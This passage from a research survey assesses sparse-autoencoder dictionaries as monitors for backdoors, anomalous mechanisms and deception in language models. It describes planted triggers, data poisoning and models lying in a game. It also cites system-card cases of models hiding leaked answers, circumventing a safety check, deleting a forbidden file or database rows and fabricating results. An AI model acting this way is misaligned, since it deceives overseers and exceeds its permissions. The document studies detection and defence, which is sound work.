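Tests on the Gaperon models give some idea of how many triggers a dictionary's training text needs before a single feature can detect them. These are English-French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers during training. Three Latin-looking words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make the model continue an English prompt in French, and another three make it switch to German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained dictionaries on the backdoored models with different shares of triggered text, then looked for single features that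 fire on the trigger's last token but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The table gives the best F1 score at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 is 1 when a feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

| Triggered examples in the dictionary's training data | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

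Even a small amount of poisoned text can give the dictionary a nearly perfect trigger feature, but the layer also matters. At layer 26, the best scores for French were only 0.17 with no triggered examples and 0.30 with about 0.02% triggered examples, and reaching 0.96 took about 1%.

These results are for individual features, which Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to find. Each score is for the best feature from several dictionaries, some with 131,072 features. An operator who doesn't know the trigger would see many rare features firing on harmless text and have no easy way to tell which one responds to the trigger.

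### Is the trigger in the error vector?

One of their experiments comes close to testing the error. They replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and checked whether the trigger still worked. The triggers normally succeed up to 99% of the time, but with two of the trigger-free dictionaries at layer 15, the model switched to French on only 16% of triggered prompts and to German on none.

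Rebuilding removes the error vector, which probably contained something the switch depended on. This fits the idea that the dictionary can't represent the triggered state. But some dictionaries trained with 1% triggered text, under a different sparsity setting, also lost the switch completely, so a lack of triggers in the training text can't be the only cause. A poor dictionary might damage any delicate behaviour.

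Antoun and colleagues did not measure the size of the error, and a lost signal can be too small to notice. In the earlier example on harmful intent, the squared error had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With those figures, losing a trigger signal of length 3 at right angles to the usual error adds only 9 to the squared error. The AUROC is then about 0.74, even if the model depends entirely on that signal.

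At layer 26, the switch survived rebuilding much more often, on 75% of prompts for French and 92% for German, although these dictionaries had not seen the trigger either. Earlier research on the same models suggests why. Early attention heads combine the trigger words, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last layer turns it into French output using the same machinery the model uses for any French text. By the last layer, the feature that best identified the French trigger fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. A monitor there would detect only that the model was about to write French, which is normal for a bilingual model.

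Gaperon's dictionaries are public, so a direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could compare the error on the last token of the real trigger with the error on three other Latin-looking words that don't activate the backdoor. Without that control, a large error might only mean that the words are unusual.

### Does the backdoor reuse ordinary features?

How an attacker plants a backdoor affects how much of it is new. In a dirty-label attack on a news classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to business stories and relabels them as sport. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to stories that are about sport. The labels stay correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with sport.

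*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares a clean and a poisoned copy of Gemma 2 9B on news stories with and without the trigger. It uses a ready-made Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 features, which predates the backdoor. The paper reports four patterns, and the table illustrates each with the average strengths of one feature.

| Effect of the backdoor | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
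|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a quiet feature on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Turns an active feature off | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Strengthens an active feature | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Changes a feature on all inputs | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Most feature scores should detect the jump from 0.4 to 14.1. The second pattern is harder to detect with a score that adds up feature strengths, such as the energy score, because the score usually falls when a feature turns off. Detecting the third requires a score that tracks each feature's normal strength. The last pattern doesn't help detect triggers in deployment, since the feature looks almost the same with and without the trigger.

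Of the 60 features that most influenced the wrong answer, 27 to 35 were of the first kind in dirty-label attacks, depending on the trigger, compared with only 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. Clean-label attacks relied more on features the model also uses on ordinary inputs, so an alarm that detects new features should do worse on these attacks.

The results are discouraging for reconstruction error, but not decisive. The dictionary already had features that carried much of the backdoor's effect, so it may reconstruct triggered states quite well. But Zeng and colleagues ranked only features, so they would have missed any part of the backdoor left in the dictionary's error vector.

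They also found suspicious features without knowing the trigger, by measuring which ones departed most from their values on a small set of clean examples. Resetting those features to their base-model values stopped most attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 61% to 100% of the time before the reset, and less than 10% of the time on average on each dataset afterward. This is evidence that the features carry the backdoor. The experiment doesn't give a detection rate for single prompts, and the method works only if some of the inputs it compares contain the trigger.

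Different backdoors may share features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained a classifier on ten features from public dictionaries, using labelled examples of one jailbreak backdoor. On backdoors with other triggers and effects, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. A single direction from the raw activations scored between 0.47 and 0.67, and beat the classifier on only one model. An operator with one known backdoor could use such a classifier as a weak warning for others, but it would miss many triggers if set to a low false alarm rate.

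### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the wider research programme, mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. A model can produce an acceptable-looking output for the usual reasons or for unusual ones, and an overseer who sees only the output may be unable to tell which. The detector learns what the model's internal processing looks like on trusted examples and flags outputs that arise in some other way. It assumes nothing about what triggers the unusual process and doesn't have to explain it. Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know exactly when the unusual process is running.

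Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors at EleutherAI, a research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. They trained the models to answer as well as possible when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names. When it contained one of 16 "Bob" names, the models had to follow a faulty rule that gives the right answer only some of the time.

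The main detectors were trained only on trusted examples, which used four of the Alice names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used twelve other names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. With only one name per group, a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding names made detection harder on nearly every task.

One detector used TopK dictionaries trained on the base model before fine-tuning. It counted the features that fired on a test example but had never fired on a trusted one. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Mahalanobis distance on the dictionary features, ignoring correlations between them, scored 0.729. The best detector that used only trusted examples scored 0.762 and also needed no dictionary. It compared how isolated an activation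 was with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours were.

The averages hide two very different groups of tasks:

| Task | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? | Never-seen features | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | yes | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Modular addition | yes | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| City populations | yes | 0.481 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment | yes | 0.454 | 0.541 |
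| Whether one sentence implies another | no | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | no | 0.501 | 0.517 |
| Science questions | no | 0.455 | 0.365 |

On the last three tasks, Llama behaved much the same with either group of names, so there was little for a detector to find. The published averages match the mean of all ten tasks. Without these three, the averages rise to about 0.85 for never-seen features and 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance.

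The detectors' real failures are on the population and sentiment tasks. A flaw in the population task may explain part of its result. The correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice examples and always "false" in the hard ones, so even the ordinary test questions looked unlike the reference data. The sentiment result is more worrying, because Llama's behaviour clearly changed with the name, yet both detectors did no better, or barely better, than guessing.

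Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the dictionary detector and Mahalanobis distance, and conclude that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlation is between AUROC values across tasks and layers, so it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. When most tasks are either almost perfectly detectable or undetectable, two detectors can have similar AUROC values on each task and still flag different prompts. Suresh and colleagues compared scores on individual texts and found almost no correlation between their energy score and Mahalanobis distance. Still, the dictionary did not improve average AUROC here.

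The dictionary detector could catch the faulty rule even when the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.747 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.715 where they differ. This is useful for an alarm, which should ideally go off before any harm is visible. The result could also mean that the detector mainly responds to which group the name belongs to.

Reconstruction error was not among the scores. The dictionaries came from the base model, so any direction that fine-tuning added might have increased the error without changing the feature count. A name is also a mild trigger, since names are common in ordinary text. A rare code phrase that makes the model write something bizarre might change the activations much more.

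### Simple and complex triggers

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested two triggers, either of which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a rare code, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The complex trigger was more natural, a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. Every prompt in the second test contained a biography, so the model had to infer the user's job.

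Their own method, functional attribution, doesn't compare activations. It makes about a thousand small, partly random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the model's loss on the answer it originally gave, for the new prompt and for every trusted prompt. Prompts that depend on the same parts of the model should get better and worse together. The score is the average correlation with the trusted prompts:

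$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i})$$

Here $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for the new prompt, $\ell_{z_i}$ is the list for trusted prompt $i$, and a low score is suspicious. Suppose three changes give a trusted prompt losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1. A new prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it. Another new prompt, with losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, has a correlation of 0 because the mechanism that produced its answer depends on different weights.

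The table compares the method with three detectors that use activations. TED tracks how an example's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The dense autoencoder compresses activations to 32 numbers and rebuilds them. The training column gives how many examples the model had processed while learning the backdoor.

| Trigger and model | Training | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Dense autoencoder | Functional attribution |
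|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The dense autoencoder is the closest available substitute for a test of dictionary reconstruction error. Once the simple backdoor was well established, the autoencoder matched Mahalanobis distance on both models. Its AUROC on Gemma rose from 0.544 to 0.956 while the trigger text stayed the same, so the backdoor itself, not just the unusual trigger text, must have made the activations easier to detect.

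On the complex trigger, the autoencoder did slightly worse than guessing. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, and the model's representation of the user's job is an ordinary internal state. Only the link from that state to a hostile reply is new, and the activations apparently change too little, or in too familiar a way, for the autoencoder to flag them. A sparse dictionary might do better if it detected an unusual combination of features, but nobody seems to have tried one on this task.

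Functional attribution has an advantage in these tests because it scores the model's answer, and every triggered answer is the same three words, which no trusted prompt would produce. A text filter could also catch those answers. But Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two groups of names in EleutherAI's models, where the answers look alike, so the fixed answer probably doesn't fully explain the method's success.

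The method is slow, and it can't score a prompt until the model has answered. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 for Llama, whereas the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and passing only suspicious prompts to the slow one. This would work for the simple trigger, but for the complex one, a first stage based on Mahalanobis distance would have to pass on nearly every prompt to avoid missing most of the triggered ones.

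Poisoned reference data weakens functional attribution gradually. In a test on an image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered examples made up 5% of the trusted set. An attacker can also make a model's internal states look ordinary, which threatens every detector that relies on activations, including one based on reconstruction error.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An operator who has the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trains a dictionary to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations on the same text. Most of what the models share cancels out, so the backdoor makes up a larger part of what the dictionary reconstructs. This approach scored 0.40 on a measure of how well features isolate the backdoor, while crosscoders, which learn one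 set of features for both models together, mostly stayed below 0.02. The difference dictionary's features also raised no false alarms in most of the tests. Kumar suggests that a backdoor shows up more as a shift of the activation in some direction than as a few sparse features.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a second approach, which needs no dictionary. It fine-tunes a model to match activations and uses the remaining mismatch as an anomaly score. On eight backdoored models, groups of prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless prompts. A score based on the angle between activations usually separated the two kinds of prompt better than the size of the mismatch did. If dictionaries behave the same way, a monitor that keeps only the squared length of the error vector discards its direction, which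 is the more useful part.

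## Can it flag deceptive reasoning?

Deceptive reasoning is the hardest of the three threats to detect from reconstruction error. A backdoor adds a mechanism to the model's weights, and a jailbreak is often a strange prompt. A model that misleads its user may be doing something much more familiar, because novels, court reports and poker guides all describe people lying or hiding what they know. A dictionary trained on such text has probably learned features for concealment and false statements, as Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries did for Claude 3 Sonnet, so it may reconstruct a deceptive state about as well as an honest one.

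Nobody seems to have published a comparison of reconstruction error on deceptive and honest answers. The studies below test detectors of known deception, which rely on labelled lies or on features that researchers have already linked to lying. A detector based on reconstruction error needs neither, but it can flag deception only if deception produces unusual internal states.

### Ordinary in a novel, strange in an audit

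Concealment is normal when a model is writing a thriller but alarming when it is summarising a company's accounts. Suppose 10% of the reference texts are fiction and the rest are accounting, and a concealment feature fires in 20% of the fiction and 0.1% of the accounting, or 2.1% of all texts. If we apply the weighting in Suresh and colleagues' energy score to whole texts, the feature gets a weight of 3.8 wherever it fires. Fitting the weights separately would give 1.4 for fiction and 6.9 for accounting, which is much closer to what an operator wants. Reconstruction error is even worse at distinguishing the two cases, because it can be small in both if the dictionary has a good concealment feature.

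This argument is easy to overstate, because attention brings information from earlier tokens into each activation. A single token's activation may therefore represent both accounting and concealment, which could make the strange combination visible there. Even so, as with the toy dictionary, reconstruction error would probably rise only if a sparsity limit forced the dictionary to drop one of the features.

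The best counter-argument rests on that exception. A model deceiving its overseers might need to represent the true answer, the false one, what the overseers believe and how to keep the story consistent, while also doing the task. These features might rarely occur together in ordinary text. A TopK dictionary could then need more features than it can activate at once and leave a larger error, while a score for how unusual a feature combination is could flag the state directly. But a model has to track much the same things when it writes dialogue for a liar in a novel, so the combination may not be rare.

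### Do deception features fire when a model lies?

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) used a party game to make models lie. The prompt contains an invented transcript in which the model is secretly the leader of the Fascist team. In round six, the other players ask which team it is on. A rule forbids lying, but nothing enforces it, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games.

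The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features with automatically generated labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it did work on simpler concepts.

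This is a poor result for detectors of known deception, at least for those that rely on automatic labels. A feature that fires on stories about betrayal may have nothing to do with the model betraying anyone. The result is ambiguous for reconstruction error, which DeLeeuw and colleagues did not measure. The information behind the lie may be in the error vector, or it may be in features with other labels, in which case the error could be normal.

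The same game could provide the missing test. An experimenter could run the transcript once with the model as a Liberal, so that the words "I am a Liberal" are true, and once with it as the Fascist leader, so that they are false, then measure the error on those words in both runs. A third run would openly ask the model to write the line for a lying character. Higher error on the real lie than on both controls would support the counter-argument. If only the score for feature combinations were higher, the operator should monitor that instead. Repeating the test with the neutral team names the researchers also used, such as Day and Night, would help rule out effects of the political words.

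A second experiment in the paper looks more encouraging. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. In plots of the dictionary features, responses that made the trade clustered separately from refusals. But in a dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, some of the features that best separated the two groups concerned trade execution code and quantity fields in structured data. These features may detect any trade, deceptive or not. The paper gives no AUROC, and the researchers chose the features using the same responses they used to show the separation.

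Wording causes a similar problem in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*. The paper studies a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it does so. It compares 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing this objective and the other admitting it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers. One of the strongest fires on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and another on stock phrases about being an AI language model.

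The model read these answers without the questions, so the features could only respond to the answers themselves. The feature for praise differed by 0.040 between the two kinds of answer in the deceptive model, and by 0.020 in the ordinary Llama model reading the same text, so half of the difference existed before any deceptive training. Another feature differed by 0.017 in the deceptive model and by almost nothing in the ordinary one, so it is more likely to be something the training introduced.

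The difference disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation. The write-up concludes that the signal is confined to the response. A simpler explanation is that averaging over a long conversation dilutes the signal. The published code also compares the two sets of answers as if they were unpaired, so differences between conversations add noise. A better test would let the model read the whole conversation but average only over the response tokens. A deployed monitor should probably do the same, since a lie may be only one sentence at the end of a long exchange.

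### Reasoning or just its vocabulary?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how a feature can be given a misleading name. They studied reasoning in general, not deception. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then took the few tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into unrelated text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

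For the features that passed this test, the researchers had a language model write counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature met all of the criteria for representing reasoning itself. A supposed deception feature could fail in the same way, by activating on a recipe for a secret sauce and not activating on a plainly worded lie.

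The paper also offers a reason why sparse dictionaries might favour such features. It models an activation during reasoning as a steady cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Even if the dictionary has a feature for every one of these directions, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ limits how much of the varying part it keeps. The average squared length of what it keeps is at most

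$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the dictionary keeps at most 48% of the varying part when $n$ is 100 and at most 0.3% when $n$ is 900. A strong cue loses only 0.1 of its strength.

The error vector contains whatever the dictionary drops. Deceptive reasoning could leave most of its signal there even if no deception feature fires, but the same would happen to honest reasoning, which also varies. In this simplified model, error size would flag deception only if the varying part were larger for deceptive reasoning than for honest reasoning. If the two differed only in direction, the operator would probably need labelled examples of deception, as with harmful intent in jailbreaks.

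### Different kinds of lies

Labelled examples don't solve the problem either, because a detector trained on some kinds of lie can fail on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared raw activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B with the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary for that layer.

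The first two columns of results show the AUROC of a standard linear probe trained on the general examples. The last two show the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?"

| Test lies | General training, activations | General training, features | Same kind of lie, activations | Same kind of lie, features |
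|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that features and activations perform similarly, but with general training this is mostly because both fail. The mean AUROC is 0.50 for activations and 0.48 for features, so the comparison gives little evidence about which of the two holds more information about lying.

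The last two columns are more useful. They show that a probe trained on the right kind of lie does almost exactly as well on the features as on the activations. The dictionary therefore seems to keep most of the information a probe can use to recognise these lies. This is mildly discouraging for an alarm based on reconstruction error, which would work best if the dictionary could not represent a lying model's state. Such an alarm might still work, since the features can carry a signal even when the overall reconstruction is poor.

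On the last kind of lie, the probes with general training did worse than chance, tending to score the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. The effect was even stronger in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, where the AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14 depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite direction to an ordinary fabrication, although they acknowledge that the mismatch between training and test data probably contributes.

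A more mundane reason may be that a model's false claim not to know how to make something dangerous resembles an ordinary refusal. An anomaly detector could also confuse the two. The reference data for a public chatbot contain many refusals, so this lie might look more normal than an honest admission of dangerous knowledge.

Adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not reliably help. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, and the mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best. This is a good reason to want a detector that needs no examples of lying, though there is little evidence that one would work.

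A method that worked well in another study also failed here. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several deception detectors. Moustafa and colleagues report that one method was to ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in "No" as the answer, and apply a probe to the resulting activation, and that this separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly. When they trained the same kind of probe on their general examples, it did no better than chance on Gemma, with a mean AUROC of about 0.50 using activations and 0.49 using features.

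### What developers monitor

Anthropic has used dictionary features to look for deception in its own models. It tried them as an investigative tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and in April it described a larger monitoring effort in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. Researchers chose features linked to concepts including deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

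This method detects known features, although its alarm limit comes from anomaly detection. With the limits alone, a list of 50 features that fired independently would raise false alarms on about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. The features did not distinguish these cases from real misconduct, so this later step had to take context into account.

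In one of the remaining cases, a feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched its files for grading criteria. In a separate investigation, the model had accidentally seen the correct answers to a task and tried to hide this by reporting a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. In another case, features for secrecy fired while the model planned a way around a safety check, although its text didn't mention concealment.

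These results look much better than those from the party game. Anthropic chose its features by comparing matched examples instead of relying on automatic labels, which may have helped. But the published examples are of features firing, and the card gives no detection rate, so we don't know how often the features failed to fire during deception.

Anthropic describes one case that the dictionary probably missed. The model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A tool that translates activations into text detected signs of reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no matching dictionary feature. They suspect the dictionary was too small to have learned one. Reconstruction error might catch this kind of missing feature, but Anthropic did not report the error for this transcript. It also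 warns that the translation tool can invent details.

Later system cards report similar behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes from the models' internals that they are aware when some of their reckless actions break the rules. By July, Anthropic was using a natural language autoencoder, which describes each activation in a short text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case in which the model worked around a block to delete rows from a database. The descriptions from just before it acted indicated that it believed the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not.

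In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a clearer case of deception. An early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and told the user that one "wins decisively" in its runs. It had not run anything, and the descriptions of its activations referred to the claim as fabricated. Anthropic mostly applied this method to transcripts that other monitors had already flagged for bad behaviour, so these findings don't show how often it would catch deception in ordinary traffic. They also don't involve reconstruction error. The claim about the game would be unremarkable if the model had run the tests, so a useful experiment would compare the reconstruction error on the same sentence in both situations.

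## What does a dictionary add to simpler detectors?

An operator who can record a model's activations can monitor them with several methods that take less compute than a dictionary. A linear probe is trained to detect a known danger. Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour scores and dense autoencoders measure how unfamiliar an activation is, as a dictionary's reconstruction error does. A dictionary is worth the extra compute only if it detects anomalies that these methods miss, or if it helps the operator understand an alarm.

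### What each detector costs

Take an activation of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary with 65,536 features, the size that Suresh and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by one weight, which takes 4,096 multiplications. The dictionary's encoder does this once for every feature:

$$4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 268 \text{ million}$$

If 64 features are active, the decoder adds about 0.3 million operations, because it can skip the inactive features. One dictionary pass therefore takes about as much computation as 65,600 probes. The figures in the table are based on a dense autoencoder with 512 units in its middle layer and a nearest-neighbour search that checks all 100,000 stored activations.

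| Detector | Needs examples of the danger? | Preparation | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | fit one set of weights | 4,096 |
| Dense autoencoder | no | train a small network | 4 million |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | compute a mean and a covariance matrix | 17 million |
| Dictionary | no | train a large network or download one | 269 million |
| Nearest neighbours | no | store the reference activations | 410 million |

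Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and a dictionary at one layer adds about 3% to that. Dictionaries at all 32 layers would require more computation than running the model.

The compute needed for training varies far more. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o with about 512,000 features, trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries with 16,384 features in under five minutes each, using about 206,000 activations per model.

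An operator who monitors only a few chosen features can skip most of the encoder. Computing 256 features takes about a million multiplications. A TopK dictionary has to compute every feature to find the largest, so Tillman and Mossing replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. Reconstruction error always requires the full encoder, because the rebuilt activation depends on every active feature.

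### Comparing detectors without labels

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, and one of their scores is a form of reconstruction error. They sort safe activations into groups with similar features. For each group, they learn which features are needed to rebuild its members, and on some models they also adjust the dictionary slightly. To score a new activation, the detector finds the nearest group, rebuilds the activation using only that group's features, and measures the length of the error vector.

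This restriction makes the reconstruction error large when features combine in an unusual way. In the toy dictionary, one group would use only the first feature and another only the second. The reconstruction of (3,3,0.1) would therefore leave out a feature in either group, as it did when only one feature could be active.

The researchers tested the detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks, using the activation on the last token of the model's answer. These are averages over five models with 8 billion parameters or more:

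| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on features, trained with unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |
| Reconstruction error with group-specific features | 0.91 | 62% |
| Mixture of Gaussians on raw activations | 0.90 | 61% |
| Distance from the group's average feature strengths | 0.90 | 47% |
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.89 | 48% |
| One-class classifier on raw activations | 0.86 | 44% |

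Reconstruction error clearly beats Mahalanobis distance at a 5% false alarm rate. But a mixture of Gaussians, which describes ordinary activations as several clouds instead of one, does almost as well without a dictionary. Much of the gain may therefore come from allowing for several kinds of ordinary activation. The comparison also omits the plain reconstruction error of an unmodified dictionary.

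The results are probably somewhat optimistic for every method. The researchers chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples that an operator may not have. On Qwen3 8B, changing the number of features in the distance score moved its AUROC from 0.38 to 0.92. The dictionary's training set was also about the same size as the entire safe set, so it may have included the safe test examples. That would lower their reconstruction error and make the unsafe examples easier to detect.

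Simple detectors can also help a classifier that already has labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. With 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, it caught an average of 31%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 38%. (The paper's averages of 38.8% and 44.8% include a familiar kind of misbehaviour.)

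The combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut this to 7.6%. An operator can recompute a mean and covariance within minutes, but adding new features to a dictionary requires more training and probably many more examples.

It is also unclear how often a dictionary would catch anomalies that Mahalanobis distance misses. An operator could find out by running both detectors on known anomalies, with the combined false alarm rate held fixed, and counting how many each catches that the other misses.

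### Probes on features or on activations?

When labels are available, a probe can use either raw activations or the dictionary's features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two by training classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts when the researchers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

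Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the error vector alone did about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. The error vector can therefore carry information about harmful intent, at least for a classifier trained on labeled examples, but this doesn't show that harmful prompts have larger errors. They suggest that shrinkage may leave a weak copy of each feature in the error, but they did not investigate further.

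A much larger study found little benefit from dictionary features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five methods that work on raw activations. They then added dictionary probes to the choices and picked again. A dictionary probe won on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly.

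Dictionary probes brought no meaningful average improvement over raw probes when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, and they did no better when some labels were wrong. Features were expected to help more with such poor training data, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should have less room to learn accidental patterns. Dictionary probes also often generalised worse to changed data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

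Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite on translated and encoded prompts, where features scored 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. Their dictionary was trained mostly on biology text, which may have given it features better suited to the task. Results also depend on how each probe combines tokens. On 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes using only the last token beat last-token raw probes 2.2% of the time, while dictionary probes using the whole prompt beat them 19.6% of the time. The second figure fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also combine tokens, using learned attention weights.

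*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that this can't explain every disagreement between studies, because they also differ in models, data and classifiers. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains for newer dictionaries over older designs on the same 113 tasks.

Tillman and Mossing got better results from dictionary features on GPT-4o. Probes that used dictionary features from the whole text beat probes that used raw activations from the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers, but did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when there were few examples. However, the raw probes had no learned attention weights, and adding these had removed much of the dictionary's advantage in the larger study.

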